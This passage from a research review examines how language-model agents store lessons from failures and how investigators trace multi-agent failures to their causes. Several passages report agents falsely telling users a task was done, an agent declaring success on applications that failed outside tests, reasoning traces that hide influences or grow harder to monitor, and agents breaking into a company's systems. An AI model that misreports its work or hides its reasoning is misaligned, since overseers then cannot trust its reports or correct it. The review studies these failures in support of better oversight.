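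$M$ is the set of stored critiques, numbered from $r_0$, and sim measures how alike two texts are on a scale from 0 to 1. The numerator counts the critiques that nearly copy an earlier one. The denominator counts all critiques after the first, which has nothing to copy. If an agent has stored five critiques and three of the last four are near-copies, the rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen when the rate is at least 0.5, and 16 of the 50 environments (32 per cent) met this definition.

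The rate measures repeated wording, not error, so an agent that repeats a correct critique scores high and one that gives a new false explanation each time scores zero. The rate correlates strongly (0.81) with the number of trials an environment took, but part of this correlation comes from how the rate is defined. The 34 environments without frozen memories took 1.5 trials on average, so many of them had only one critique and could not show repetition.

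Dixit and colleagues next checked the content of the critiques. For each frozen environment, they took the target object from the task file's name and searched the critiques for it. None of the 121 critiques mentioned it. In one environment the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 critiques were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent had received the correct task again at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, after the psychologists' term for mistaking something one made up for something one observed.

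To test whether the false memories did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments and wiped the agent's memory before each trial. In two environments, both tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, the agent now succeeded on the first trial, whereas with its critiques it had needed seven and eight. In the other 14 it did not succeed within ten trials, and they conclude that those tasks were too hard for the model.

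That conclusion conflicts with their figures. They list how many trials each environment took in the original logs, and 10 of the 14 supposedly impossible ones took nine or fewer. Yet they report in their summary that the original agent solved none of the 16 within ten trials. If the listed numbers are right, GPT-3.5 solved ten tasks with critiques about the wrong object and failed the same tasks with no critiques. Either the false critiques helped, or the old and new runs differed in some other way. A new run with the usual memory could have settled this, but they did not include one.

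A simpler explanation for both this puzzle and the 0 of 121 result is that the numbering of the logged runs may not match the task files. The critiques would then have named the right object for a different task. Dixit and colleagues do not report checking for this, although each trajectory contains a line stating the task. Until someone compares those lines with the task files, the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

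Even a sound count would be a weak test. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a critique can name the mug and still be wrong about why the attempt failed.

### Two attempts to ground the critique

Dixit and colleagues tried two remedies on the 16 environments. The first was a critique with three fields: the failed step with the environment's response, the root cause in one sentence, and a new plan that names exact objects. In the second, a program did part of the diagnosis instead of the agent. It searched the trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating, then added them to the critique prompt.

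| Setup | Critiques naming the right object | Environments solved within ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reflexion logs, GPT-3.5 | 0 of 121 | 0 or 12 of 16 (the figures conflict) |
| No memory, GPT-3.5 | – | 2 of 16 |
| Three-field critique, GPT-3.5 | Not reported | 2 of 16 |
| Failures extracted by program, GPT-3.5 | 134 of 156 (86%) | 3 of 16 |
| Ordinary Reflexion, GPT-4o-mini | 142 of 142 | 2 of 16 |

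The program also cut the average repetition rate from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only one more environment than it did with no memory, which could easily be luck. That environment was another mug-and-lamp task, in which the agent had been following a search plan for a different room.

The 86 per cent also needs care, because the new prompt states the task, including the object, just above the list of failures and tells the model to name exact objects. A model could copy the word "mug" from the prompt without understanding any better what had gone wrong. The results do support including two fields in a record: the exact wording of the task, and a quotation of the failed action with the response it got. Software can fill in both. Whether these fields make a model's "root cause" sentence more accurate remains untested.

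The remedy did no better on programming. On four HumanEval problems with repetitive critiques, the program supplied the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both before and after the change, gaining one problem and losing another. Dixit and colleagues suspect that the structured prompt disrupted a working approach on the problem it lost. They report that average repetition fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent now solved two problems at the first attempt and wrote no critiques for them. Repetition rose on the other two.

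A critique can be wrong for several reasons, and each would need a different fix. The feedback may show only that the attempt failed, so the model has to guess why. The scaffolding may store that guess without anyone checking it. Or the model may be unable to do the task or recognise its error, in which case a better record won't help much.

### Feedback that names the error

Dixit and colleagues favour poor feedback as the explanation. Frozen memories were least common on HumanEval (17 per cent of problems that needed a critique), where tests can show which case failed. They were more common in ALFWorld (32 per cent) and the simulated shop WebShop (82 per cent), where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. More than half of the critiques in WebShop's frozen memories described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, but not the size, colour or price limit that the item failed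 to meet.

Their figures for HotpotQA, the question-answering benchmark, do not belong in this comparison. They report 46 per cent of questions as frozen and an average repetition rate of 0.059, but if 46 per cent of questions had a rate of at least 0.5, the average would be at least 0.23. According to their text, the 46 per cent are questions the agent never got right, and 0.059 is how often a retry corrected a wrong answer.

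The remaining benchmarks differ in much more than their feedback, but *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the error messages. Agents had to convert recipes through an API whose rules they could not easily guess, and could retry up to five times. With the least informative message, agents learned only that validation had failed. A longer version gave the diagnosis in plain English, for example that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine. The third version added the exact replacement as a machine-readable suggestion. Each model made 30 attempts with each version.

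| Error message | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic failure | 10.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Diagnosis in plain English | 60.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Diagnosis and structured suggestion | 96.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |

A plain diagnosis greatly helped all three models, which supports the view that agents often fail because they lack information. The structured suggestion improved results further, but its advantage for GPT-4o-mini was only four attempts and may be due to chance.

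Canedo and Chethan present this as evidence that structure helps more than longer text, but the structured message also contained the answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, the plain-English messages included the literal fix by mistake, and agents that received them did about as well as agents with structured suggestions. This suggests that the answer mattered more than the format, although some of the task descriptions also gave away answers, so that comparison was confounded too.

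On one task, agents given the structured suggestion did worse than agents given the plain diagnosis. The task was to scale a recipe from 4 servings to 6.5 by multiplying each amount by 1.625, so 2 cups became 3.25. Agents with the plain diagnosis succeeded in 8 of 9 attempts, and agents with the structured suggestion succeeded in 6 of 9. The difference is only two attempts, so it mainly shows that structure isn't guaranteed to help when the model can work out the answer itself.

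In a second test, on an invented billing API, plain diagnoses raised success only from 45.6 to 47.8 per cent, while structured suggestions raised it to 100. Canedo and Chethan warn that a perfect score is unsurprising when the same people wrote the method and the rules. Knowing which rule a request broke may also be of little use to an agent that cannot find out what would satisfy that rule. A failure record should therefore keep the tool's error message word for word and put any known fix in a separate field, since either can be right when the other is wrong.

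The experiment shows that better feedback helps an agent repair a request. None of these agents wrote critiques, so it did not test whether better feedback would also help them explain the failure more accurately.

### Review by other models before storage

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which better feedback would not have helped. A company's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries to do so anyway, and the payment is rejected. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores the advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

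Zhu and colleagues call it the Self-Confirmation Trap when an agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that recommends or excuses that error. Neither an accurate note that the payment failed nor a new error that appears only in the lesson counts. This definition is stricter than searching for an object's name, because someone has to compare the lesson with the rules and with what happened.

Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, separates the work that a Reflexion agent does alone:

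1. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four trajectories with the rules and the feedback, and writes candidate lessons that include the conditions under which they apply.
3. The two models that did the task vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores it only if both approve.

Zhu and colleagues used MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7. Three people judged stored lessons from customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, without knowing which method had produced them. When an agent drew lessons from its own single run, 22 per cent of the lessons fell into the trap. The figure was 11 per cent for the best competing method, in which one model compares four of its own runs, and 5 per cent for Execute-Distill-Verify.

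Zhu and colleagues also tested the vote alone, on a fixed pool of lessons of which 80 per cent were correct. One reviewer rejected 60 per cent of the wrong lessons and the other 68 per cent. Requiring both to approve raised this to 88 per cent, but also rejected 18 per cent of the correct lessons. If the reviewers missed wrong lessons independently, both would miss about 13 per cent of them (0.40 × 0.32), which is close to the 12 per cent observed. The two models therefore seem to have shared few blind spots on these tasks, which gives some support to the US agencies' advice to have a different model family check an incident. But Zhu and colleagues do not report the size of the pool, so the precision of these figures is unknown.

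The same researchers tested how a wrong lesson affects later behaviour. They chose new tasks for which the memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed as a trap, and ran each task under three conditions, with 60 runs per condition.

| What happened to the wrong lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left in memory | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
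| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Only one lesson changed between conditions, so this is good evidence that a false diagnosis in memory causes further failures. It also suggests that correcting a record is better than deleting it. However, the test used cases where a wrong lesson was sure to turn up, and the benefit over all tasks is much smaller. Adding the vote raised success in the shop from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for an agent with no memory. Adding a double vote to the best rival method gained 0.4 points. Most of the improvement came from the earlier steps, in which the models attempt the task several times and compare the runs.

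A record could adopt this with a reviewer field showing who approved the cause and what evidence they had. Zhu and colleagues did not have the reviewers rerun the task to test a lesson, so approval is still only an opinion about existing evidence.

### Lessons linked to their evidence

A reviewer's approval of a lesson does not help an agent decide later whether the lesson applies. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent check for itself. The paper first examines 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 52 per cent of the failures to a stored lesson. Most often the lesson was wrong (70 cases), but agents also misused correct lessons (45) or applied them where they did not belong (41).

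One of the wrong lessons was a rule from ExpeL, the method for sharing rules across tasks. According to the rule, a lamp task in ALFWorld ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The run from which ExpeL drew the rule contradicted it, but the agent that followed the rule had no access to that run.

Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full trajectory. They prompt the agent to follow the link when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails. They compared this agent with one that had the same lessons but no links. Both agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026.

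| Memory | Average score over eight test suites | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7 per cent comes from rerunning the agent without memory, so many of these failures are due to chance. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, links raised the average on three suites from 90.9 to 92.7.

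Reading the evidence explains only part of the gain. The agent with links also did better in runs where it never opened one, by 0.6 to 12.4 points. Its prompt included instructions on when to doubt a lesson, and the other agent's did not, so those instructions may have contributed. A panel of judge models found that opening a past run changed the agent's plan 43 per cent of the time. The advantage was largest when the agent looked for a particular fact after hitting an obstacle.

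On two of the benchmarks, lessons from failed runs improved scores more than lessons from successful ones, but they were also riskier. Without links, they led the agent to fail 9.3 per cent of the tasks it normally solved on one benchmark and 9.4 per cent on the other. Links reduced these rates to 7.1 and 8.9 per cent, respectively.

This supports including a field in the incident record that points to the exact log lines behind each stated cause. The software firm's report on the florist's case could link the 50-line limit to the place in the log where the search result was cut. An engineer who doubts this cause could then check it within minutes, although the link alone would not prove it. If an agent instead blamed a faulty database but linked to no database error, that would be a warning.

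### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson that is correct when the agent stores it can also become wrong later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot* with small calendar, task and mail services, each in two versions. One version of the calendar reads participants from a field called "attendees" and the other from "guests". If an agent uses the old name, the service accepts the request, ignores the participants and reports no error.

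Agents in two groups first completed a task successfully, then received a similar one. One group did the second task on the same version, while the other was switched to a different version without warning. A third group had no earlier task. The experiment included more than 12,000 runs across six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

When the documentation left out what a value means (for example, whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest), agents without experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Valid experience raised this to 100 per cent, and outdated experience lowered it to 23 per cent. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in at least 88 per cent of runs, but those with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26 to 49 per cent, depending on the kind of change. Some of them wrote "attendees" even though the definition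 they were given listed "guests".

In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. A Reflexion-style agent would critique such a run only if its evaluator compared the stored event with the request. The florist's agent had the same problem, since its delete command worked as specified.

When the documentation was complete, adding a version number to the tool descriptions and a notice of the update raised success only from 46 to 50 per cent. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the user's request raised it to 99 per cent. In the system prompt, the same instruction lowered success to 29 per cent, because agents followed it only on the earlier task. The instruction was also nearly useless when the documentation lacked the answer.

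Telling agents to read back what the service had stored worked more reliably. Their success rate was 91 per cent with complete documentation and 69 per cent without it. Agents still made the old mistake first, then noticed and corrected it. This took more than twice as many calls to the model.

A lesson or incident record still needs fields for the version and for an expiry or review date, but software should act on them. The scaffolding could compare the recorded version with the one now running and withhold the lesson if they differ. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it would help even with nothing to replace the lesson, since agents without experience did far better than agents with outdated experience. The comparison would miss any change a supplier made to a tool without changing its version number, so checking the result is still safer.

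Researchers may have overlooked the problem because of how they test memory. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checks the result, agents copied the step and succeeded 88 per cent of the time after a change. When the agents had produced the history themselves, they succeeded 46 per cent of the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap in the literature. It surveyed 435 works on what agents keep between sessions and found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to governing, repairing or giving it up.

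### Stored incident histories in operations work

The experiments so far used lessons of a few sentences. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, tested something closer to an archive of incident reports. Their agents repair online services made up of many small programs. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so they could grade each diagnosis against a known cause, which is not possible in most studies of self-critiques.

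Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and faced the same 200 incidents in the same order. Some agents started each incident with no record of earlier ones, while others had the full history of earlier incidents, with a summary they had written. Li and colleagues propose a system that instead stores playbooks, which describe how to recognise and repair a type of fault. Small programs called detectors monitor the live service and suggest a playbook when its conditions seem to hold.

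| What the agent had from earlier incidents | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Histories, retrieved by similarity of text | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Histories, chosen by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

Li and colleagues found that an agent free to browse the whole archive did much worse than one with no archive. Once an early history looked relevant, the agent kept pursuing the cause recorded there, even when later evidence pointed to a different one. Retrieving incidents by similarity had a different weakness, because similar symptoms often had different causes.

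Playbooks avoided this harm, but they improved the agent's speed more than its accuracy. They raised accuracy by 2.7 points over no memory, or about five incidents in 200. In a separate test on 30 recurring faults, playbooks cut the median repair time from 584 to 282 seconds, but the agent fully resolved 18 incidents with them and 19 without. In another 30 incidents with unfamiliar faults, detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks nine times. The agent rejected them after checking them against the live service, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

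These results are a reason to store symptoms and causes separately, and to add a test that later readers can use to check for the same cause. In the florist's case, the test could be whether any search returns more than 50 lines. Another shop could run it without reading the rest of her incident record.

Li and colleagues also tested an independent check on success. An agent had to get 11 applications running from their source code. Working alone, it declared success every time, but only four applications passed an outside test. When a separate agent wrote health checks from a person's requirements, all 11 passed. The process took more than twice as long because the first agent had to resume work whenever a check failed. An incident record should therefore state who decided that the failure was over, and by what test.

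### How much depends on the model

GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, showed the clearest sign of limited capability. In the tests by Dixit and colleagues, it solved only 2 of the 16 environments even though it named the right object in every critique. The extreme confusion of mugs with tomatoes may therefore have been specific to GPT-3.5, if it happened at all. GPT-4o-mini also failed in a new way, by copying the numbered plans in its critiques into the game as if they were commands.

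Limited capability can't explain most of the later findings. Xu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both studied failures that stored memory caused on tasks the same models usually complete without it. Poor feedback best explains the silent changes, because the service hid the failure and agents mostly recovered once they looked at the result. The travel certificate is a better example of a missing check, since the rules already contained the answer.

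The problem of bad lessons therefore extends to models in use in 2026, though in a milder form than in the GPT-3.5 logs. The evidence comes mainly from smaller, cheaper models, such as the Flash versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, and larger ones may check their work more often. Checking varied widely even among the six models that Xu and colleagues tested. Qwen3.8-Flash read back its result after every change and nearly always recovered, while MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never read back their results when they had complete documentation.

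## Experiments on tracing a failure to its cause from the log

An outside reviewer with the whole log might fill in the "cause" field better than the agent that failed. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the component and the step in a trajectory that caused a failure. Most experiments on it use multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles, such as a planner and a web searcher, take turns working on one request.

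### The earliest step that would have changed the outcome

Scoring an attribution requires a definition of the right answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provided the definition that later benchmarks mostly follow, along with Who&When, a collection of annotated failures.

Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if it ends in failure and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, keep every earlier step, and adjust the later steps to fit. The result is a new trajectory, $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if the change turns failure into success:

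$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

The product is 1 for a decisive error and 0 for any other mistake.

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t):\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

Suppose the florist asks a team of four agents what she spent on roses in March. The right answer is $1,300.

| Step | Agent | Action | Result if this step is corrected |
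|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for "the March rose invoices" | Apparently nothing to correct |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens last year's March folder and reports $400, $350 and $250 | Success |
| 3 | Calculator | Runs a script that crashes | Failure, because the total is still $1,000 |
| 4 | Calculator | Repairs the script and gets $1,000 | Nothing to correct, because the sum is right |
| 5 | Writer | Tells the florist she spent $1,000 | Success, if the writer checks the dates |

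The decisive error is at step 2, although the log's only error message comes from the crash at step 3 and the only error the florist sees is the wrong total at step 5. Correcting either step 2 or step 5 would have prevented the failure, but step 2 comes first.

"Adjust the later steps" can mean two things. Suppose the writer also had a habit of dropping a digit. Zhang and colleagues correct the later actions, which would remove this second mistake along with the first and make step 2 decisive. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step. The writer might then drop the digit again, the run would still fail, and step 2 would not be decisive. Two investigators could therefore agree on every event in the log and still get different answers if they used different definitions.

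Both definitions describe an experiment, but the Who&When labels come from people who read the logs and judged what would have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position, stated in its title, that the experiment must actually be run.

### Scores on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, which were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files or calculations. Three experts divided up the logs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They marked 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers as uncertain and settled those through discussion. The work took 84 hours in total.

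Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it received the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time, but its choice of step in the shorter logs was worse than a random guess. It did best at naming the step when it received the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, but was still right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

The table gives step accuracy for 2025 and for the best results from 2026. The shorter logs average about 9 steps and the longer ones about 29.

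| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, correct answer supplied | 25.5% | 7.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, no answer supplied | 15.3% | 8.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% | Jin and colleagues |
| ReCast, trained for the task | 45.4% | 33.3% | Jin and colleagues |
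| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so the 39.3 per cent would be 11 of the 28 longer logs. Jin and colleagues used nearly the whole benchmark, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether ReCast or a prompted frontier model is better. Even the best methods of 2026 choose the wrong step in most of the longer logs.

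Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step where it went wrong. Claude Opus 5 named the correct agent in 82.1 per cent of Zheng and colleagues' longer logs, but found the correct step in only 35.7 per cent. Those logs all come from one system, in which the web-browsing agent makes more decisive errors than any other, so a model that often names that agent will score well. Naming the agent may still help a developer decide which component to examine first.

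In ReCast, a language model processes the log, and a second, smaller model ranks the steps using the first model's internal values instead of its written answer. Zheng and colleagues used a similar technique to argue that a model's internal state contains more information about the error than its answers do. When they prompted Qwen 7B to identify the faulty step in the shorter logs, it was right at most 14.3 per cent of the time, while a simple classifier using its internal state reached 47.6 per cent. But the classifier, unlike the prompted model, had been trained on logs with the answers marked, so some of the gap may come from learning where the annotators tend to place errors.

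Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, inserts errors into runs that had succeeded. ReCast found 91.4 per cent of them after training on similar logs, and GPT-5.6 Luna found 63.6 per cent without such training. Guessing also succeeds more often there, about 26 per cent of the time, but this seems too small to explain the whole difference. Planted errors may stand out more than the natural ones an investigator has to deal with.

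### When experts disagree

The florist's planner asked for "the March rose invoices" without giving a year. One expert might call this the decisive error because a clearer request would have led the searcher to the right folder, while another might say that any competent searcher would assume the current year.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often people disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. Three experienced engineers each reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The engineers often disagreed about what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write code first.

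Many failures have no single correct attribution, according to In and colleagues, who also conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the steps by the number of experts who had marked them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the shorter logs and 0.44 on the longer ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking.

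The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. Matching the experts' votes doesn't show that the steps a model chose caused the failure. Disagreement can mean that several steps were causes or that nobody could tell from the log, and only a rerun would show which. The engineers also had no shared rule, such as "choose the earliest decisive step", which would probably have brought their answers closer together. An incident record could at least keep each reviewer's choice and the action that reviewer would have preferred, as In and colleagues did, instead of reporting only the step with the most votes.

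Experts agree much more on what kind of failure occurred. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, began with 200 runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Six annotators derived the categories from the logs instead of starting with a fixed list. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which cover system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. When three annotators independently labelled 15 of the runs, they agreed with a kappa of 0.88, higher than the 0.7 that the inventors of HFACS reported for aviation.

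The test covered only fifteen runs, and identifying a type of failure is easier than finding its cause. An annotator can see that nobody checked the florist's total without deciding whether the missing check or the wrong folder caused the failure. MAST labels the run as a whole, so it suits the "type of failure" field of a record better than the "cause" field.

### Agents that audit one another

Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested whether the agents in a failed run could find the cause together. Their full procedure has five phases:

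1. A separate model reads a description of the system and lists every component where a failure could begin, including hardware and people.
2. Each agent reviews the session and reports on its own conduct and that of the others.
3. The agents read a summary of all the reports and question one another.
4. Each agent votes privately for the components it holds responsible.
5. Software combines the votes.

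The researchers built a benchmark called BLAME by planting faults in two systems, so that the cause of each failure would be known. The first is a simulated clinic where agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for invented patients, all children with cerebral palsy. Its five faults include the doctor agent misreporting a patient's pain, the robot sending false sensor data, and a parent pressing for too many therapy sessions. Some planning sessions have one fault, and others combine two or all five. The second system has twelve agents that decide on share trades, and each session has one fault, such as a news analyst inventing a corporate scandal.

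The table shows the share of cases in which each method named exactly the right components, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running every agent. In Who&When, this means naming the agent, not the step.

| Method | Who&When | Clinic | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads the whole log | 30.6% | 17.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents report, then vote without reading other reports | 55.4% | 63.3% | 85.3% |
| Agents read all the reports, then vote | 57.9% | 58.0% | 36.3% |
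| Agents also question one another, then vote | 57.9% | 42.0% | 66.7% |

Independent votes beat the single model in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Discussion mostly made the results worse. In the trading sessions, a data feed gave company results from after the simulated date, which was odd but harmless. Agents voting alone usually ignored the feed and identified the agent actually at fault. After reading that other agents found the feed suspicious, many also voted for the analyst that used it. The share of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55 per cent, while accuracy fell by 49 points.

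Human investigators can apply this by collecting each reviewer's judgement before the reviewers talk to each other. Investigators who record that four reviewers agreed should also record whether those reviewers had read one another's conclusions.

The comparison with the single model favors voting. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues combined the votes, they used the true number of faulty components to decide how many to name. If a clinic session had two planted faults, the software returned the two components with the most support. The single model had to determine the number itself, and any extra or missing component made its answer wrong. Investigators don't know the number of causes in advance. In the two BLAME systems, the independent votes also used 5 to 23 times as much computing as the single model, which got only one attempt. Using the true number doesn't make the comparison between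 independent and shared votes unfair, because both used the same rule.

In 180 clinic trials that involved a fault by the doctor, who acts first, the single model identified the right components only 3 times, while the full procedure did so 45 times. The single model usually attributed the fault to a later component or reported no fault. In the trading system, the hardest fault to identify was an analyst that appeared to argue for an investment, as it was supposed to, while undermining the case. The full procedure identified this fault in 3 of 51 runs.

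### What the log cannot settle

The decisive-error test works best when a run has one mistake. If two conditions were both necessary for the failure, correcting either one prevents it, and the rule selects the earlier one only because it is earlier. If either of two mistakes would have been enough alone, the test finds no cause. For example, if the florist's searcher opens the wrong folder and her calculator also applies the wrong tax rate, correcting one mistake leaves the other, so on a strict rerun neither is decisive. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because causes can interact. Multiple faults are also harder to find. In the clinic, the full procedure with DeepSeek was right in 68 per cent of sessions with one fault and 29 per cent of sessions with more, even though it was given the number of faults.

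An omission has no step of its own in the log. For example, nobody on the florist's team compared the invoice dates with her question. An investigator can assign this omission to the writer at step 5, but only by deciding that checking the dates was the writer's job, which the log may not show. There may also be no error message to start from. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that about 75 per cent of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without any technical error.

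Other causes arise before the log begins. If the searcher always opens the first folder in a list, the habit may come from its training. Replacing one action shows where the habit did damage but not how it developed. Benchmarks can also exclude causes by design. Jin and colleagues accept only the model's own actions as candidates, so the 50-line limit that misled the florist's first agent could never be the right answer. POIROT's list of components is broader, but it may omit a cause that is missing from the system's description.

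Repeated reruns with and without a correction, like those suggested for the florist's lost request, can answer some of these questions. To test a single step, investigators keep everything before step $t$ the same and compare two probabilities:

$$\text{effect of step } t = P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ unchanged})$$

An agent that failed once may succeed half the time when rerun from the same point without any correction, so a single successful rerun after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. If the corrected version succeeds in 9 of 10 reruns and the unchanged version in 5 of 10, the effect appears to be 40 percentage points. But if the correction had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in seven.

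Some runs can't be repeated, even with the same model and web pages. For example, another person may have replied to the agent's email in a way that nobody can reproduce. Even with fixed settings, a hosted model's outputs may differ because its calculations can vary slightly with the other requests its server is handling. An investigator also can't let an agent delete real customers' data again to find out how often it would. Investigators should therefore record whether anyone tested the stated cause by rerunning the failure, how many times, and what differed from the original conditions.

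### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace can suggest a possible cause, which investigators can then test with a rerun. If the florist's searcher wrote that the florist probably meant last year, the vague request is a likely cause, and investigators can add the year to the request and try again. If the searcher wrote that it would take the first folder in the list, they can change the order of the folders and try again.

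Traces are less reliable for ruling out causes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those traces, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers knew the hint had mattered because they had the answers given without it, but an investigator with only the trace would usually have missed it.

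These models are now old, and a model can easily use a short hint without mentioning it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests in 2025 with hints that a model had to work through before it could use them. The traces nearly always revealed the hint. This suggests that a trace is better evidence about a long calculation or a multi-step plan than about a small influence, such as one line in a system prompt.

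Newer models are not necessarily easier to investigate. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A trace that mentions nothing suspicious is therefore weaker evidence of an innocent cause. Experience with one model's traces also may not apply to the next model's, so a record that quotes a trace needs to include the exact model version.

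Reasoning traces are still worth keeping. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that monitors with access to reasoning traces detected misbehaviour better than monitors that had only the agent's actions. A trace may also contain the only sign that an agent misread a request, since the same action can have different causes. Rerunning the agent can't recover a deleted trace, because the new trace may contain a different explanation for the same action. An investigator who has the original can at least compare it with the tool calls and search results, and mark its explanation as unconfirmed until a rerun supports it.

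## Investigations of single incidents

The task in an attribution benchmark is to find one faulty step in one log. Investigators of a failure in a working system can also examine the code, the earlier warnings and the decisions around the run, and they can spend weeks doing so. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) investigates 22 failures of a single small system in this way. Two teams did the same for one large event, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

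### A required postmortem for every silent failure

Wu runs a personal assistant that collects notes, summarises them with language models and sends the results to a person through messaging apps. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and uses 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks to catch faults. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 silent failures, in which every automated indicator looked normal for a time while the system was failing.

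Before fixing such a failure, Wu and Claude, the AI model that helps to run the system, have to write a postmortem, the engineers' term for a report on a failure. It has five parts:

- the causal chain, drawn as a diagram from the first event to what the user noticed;
- the timeline, to the minute where the logs allow;
- the combination of conditions, which explains why the failure happened now and not earlier;
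- the root cause, split into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer;
- the new checks and rules that follow.

The trigger is the outside event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is the lack of something that would have let someone notice it. NASA's proximate cause differs from the trigger because it comes at the end of the chain, just before the harm. In the florist's case, the trigger might be two customers sharing an email address. The amplifier would be the key that allowed permanent deletion, and the concealer would be the lack of a message telling her which entries had been deleted.

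Wu requires the diagram first because an AI collaborator otherwise quickly matches symptoms to plausible fixes. In one case, five "fixes" preceded the discovery that copying a single file would solve the problem.

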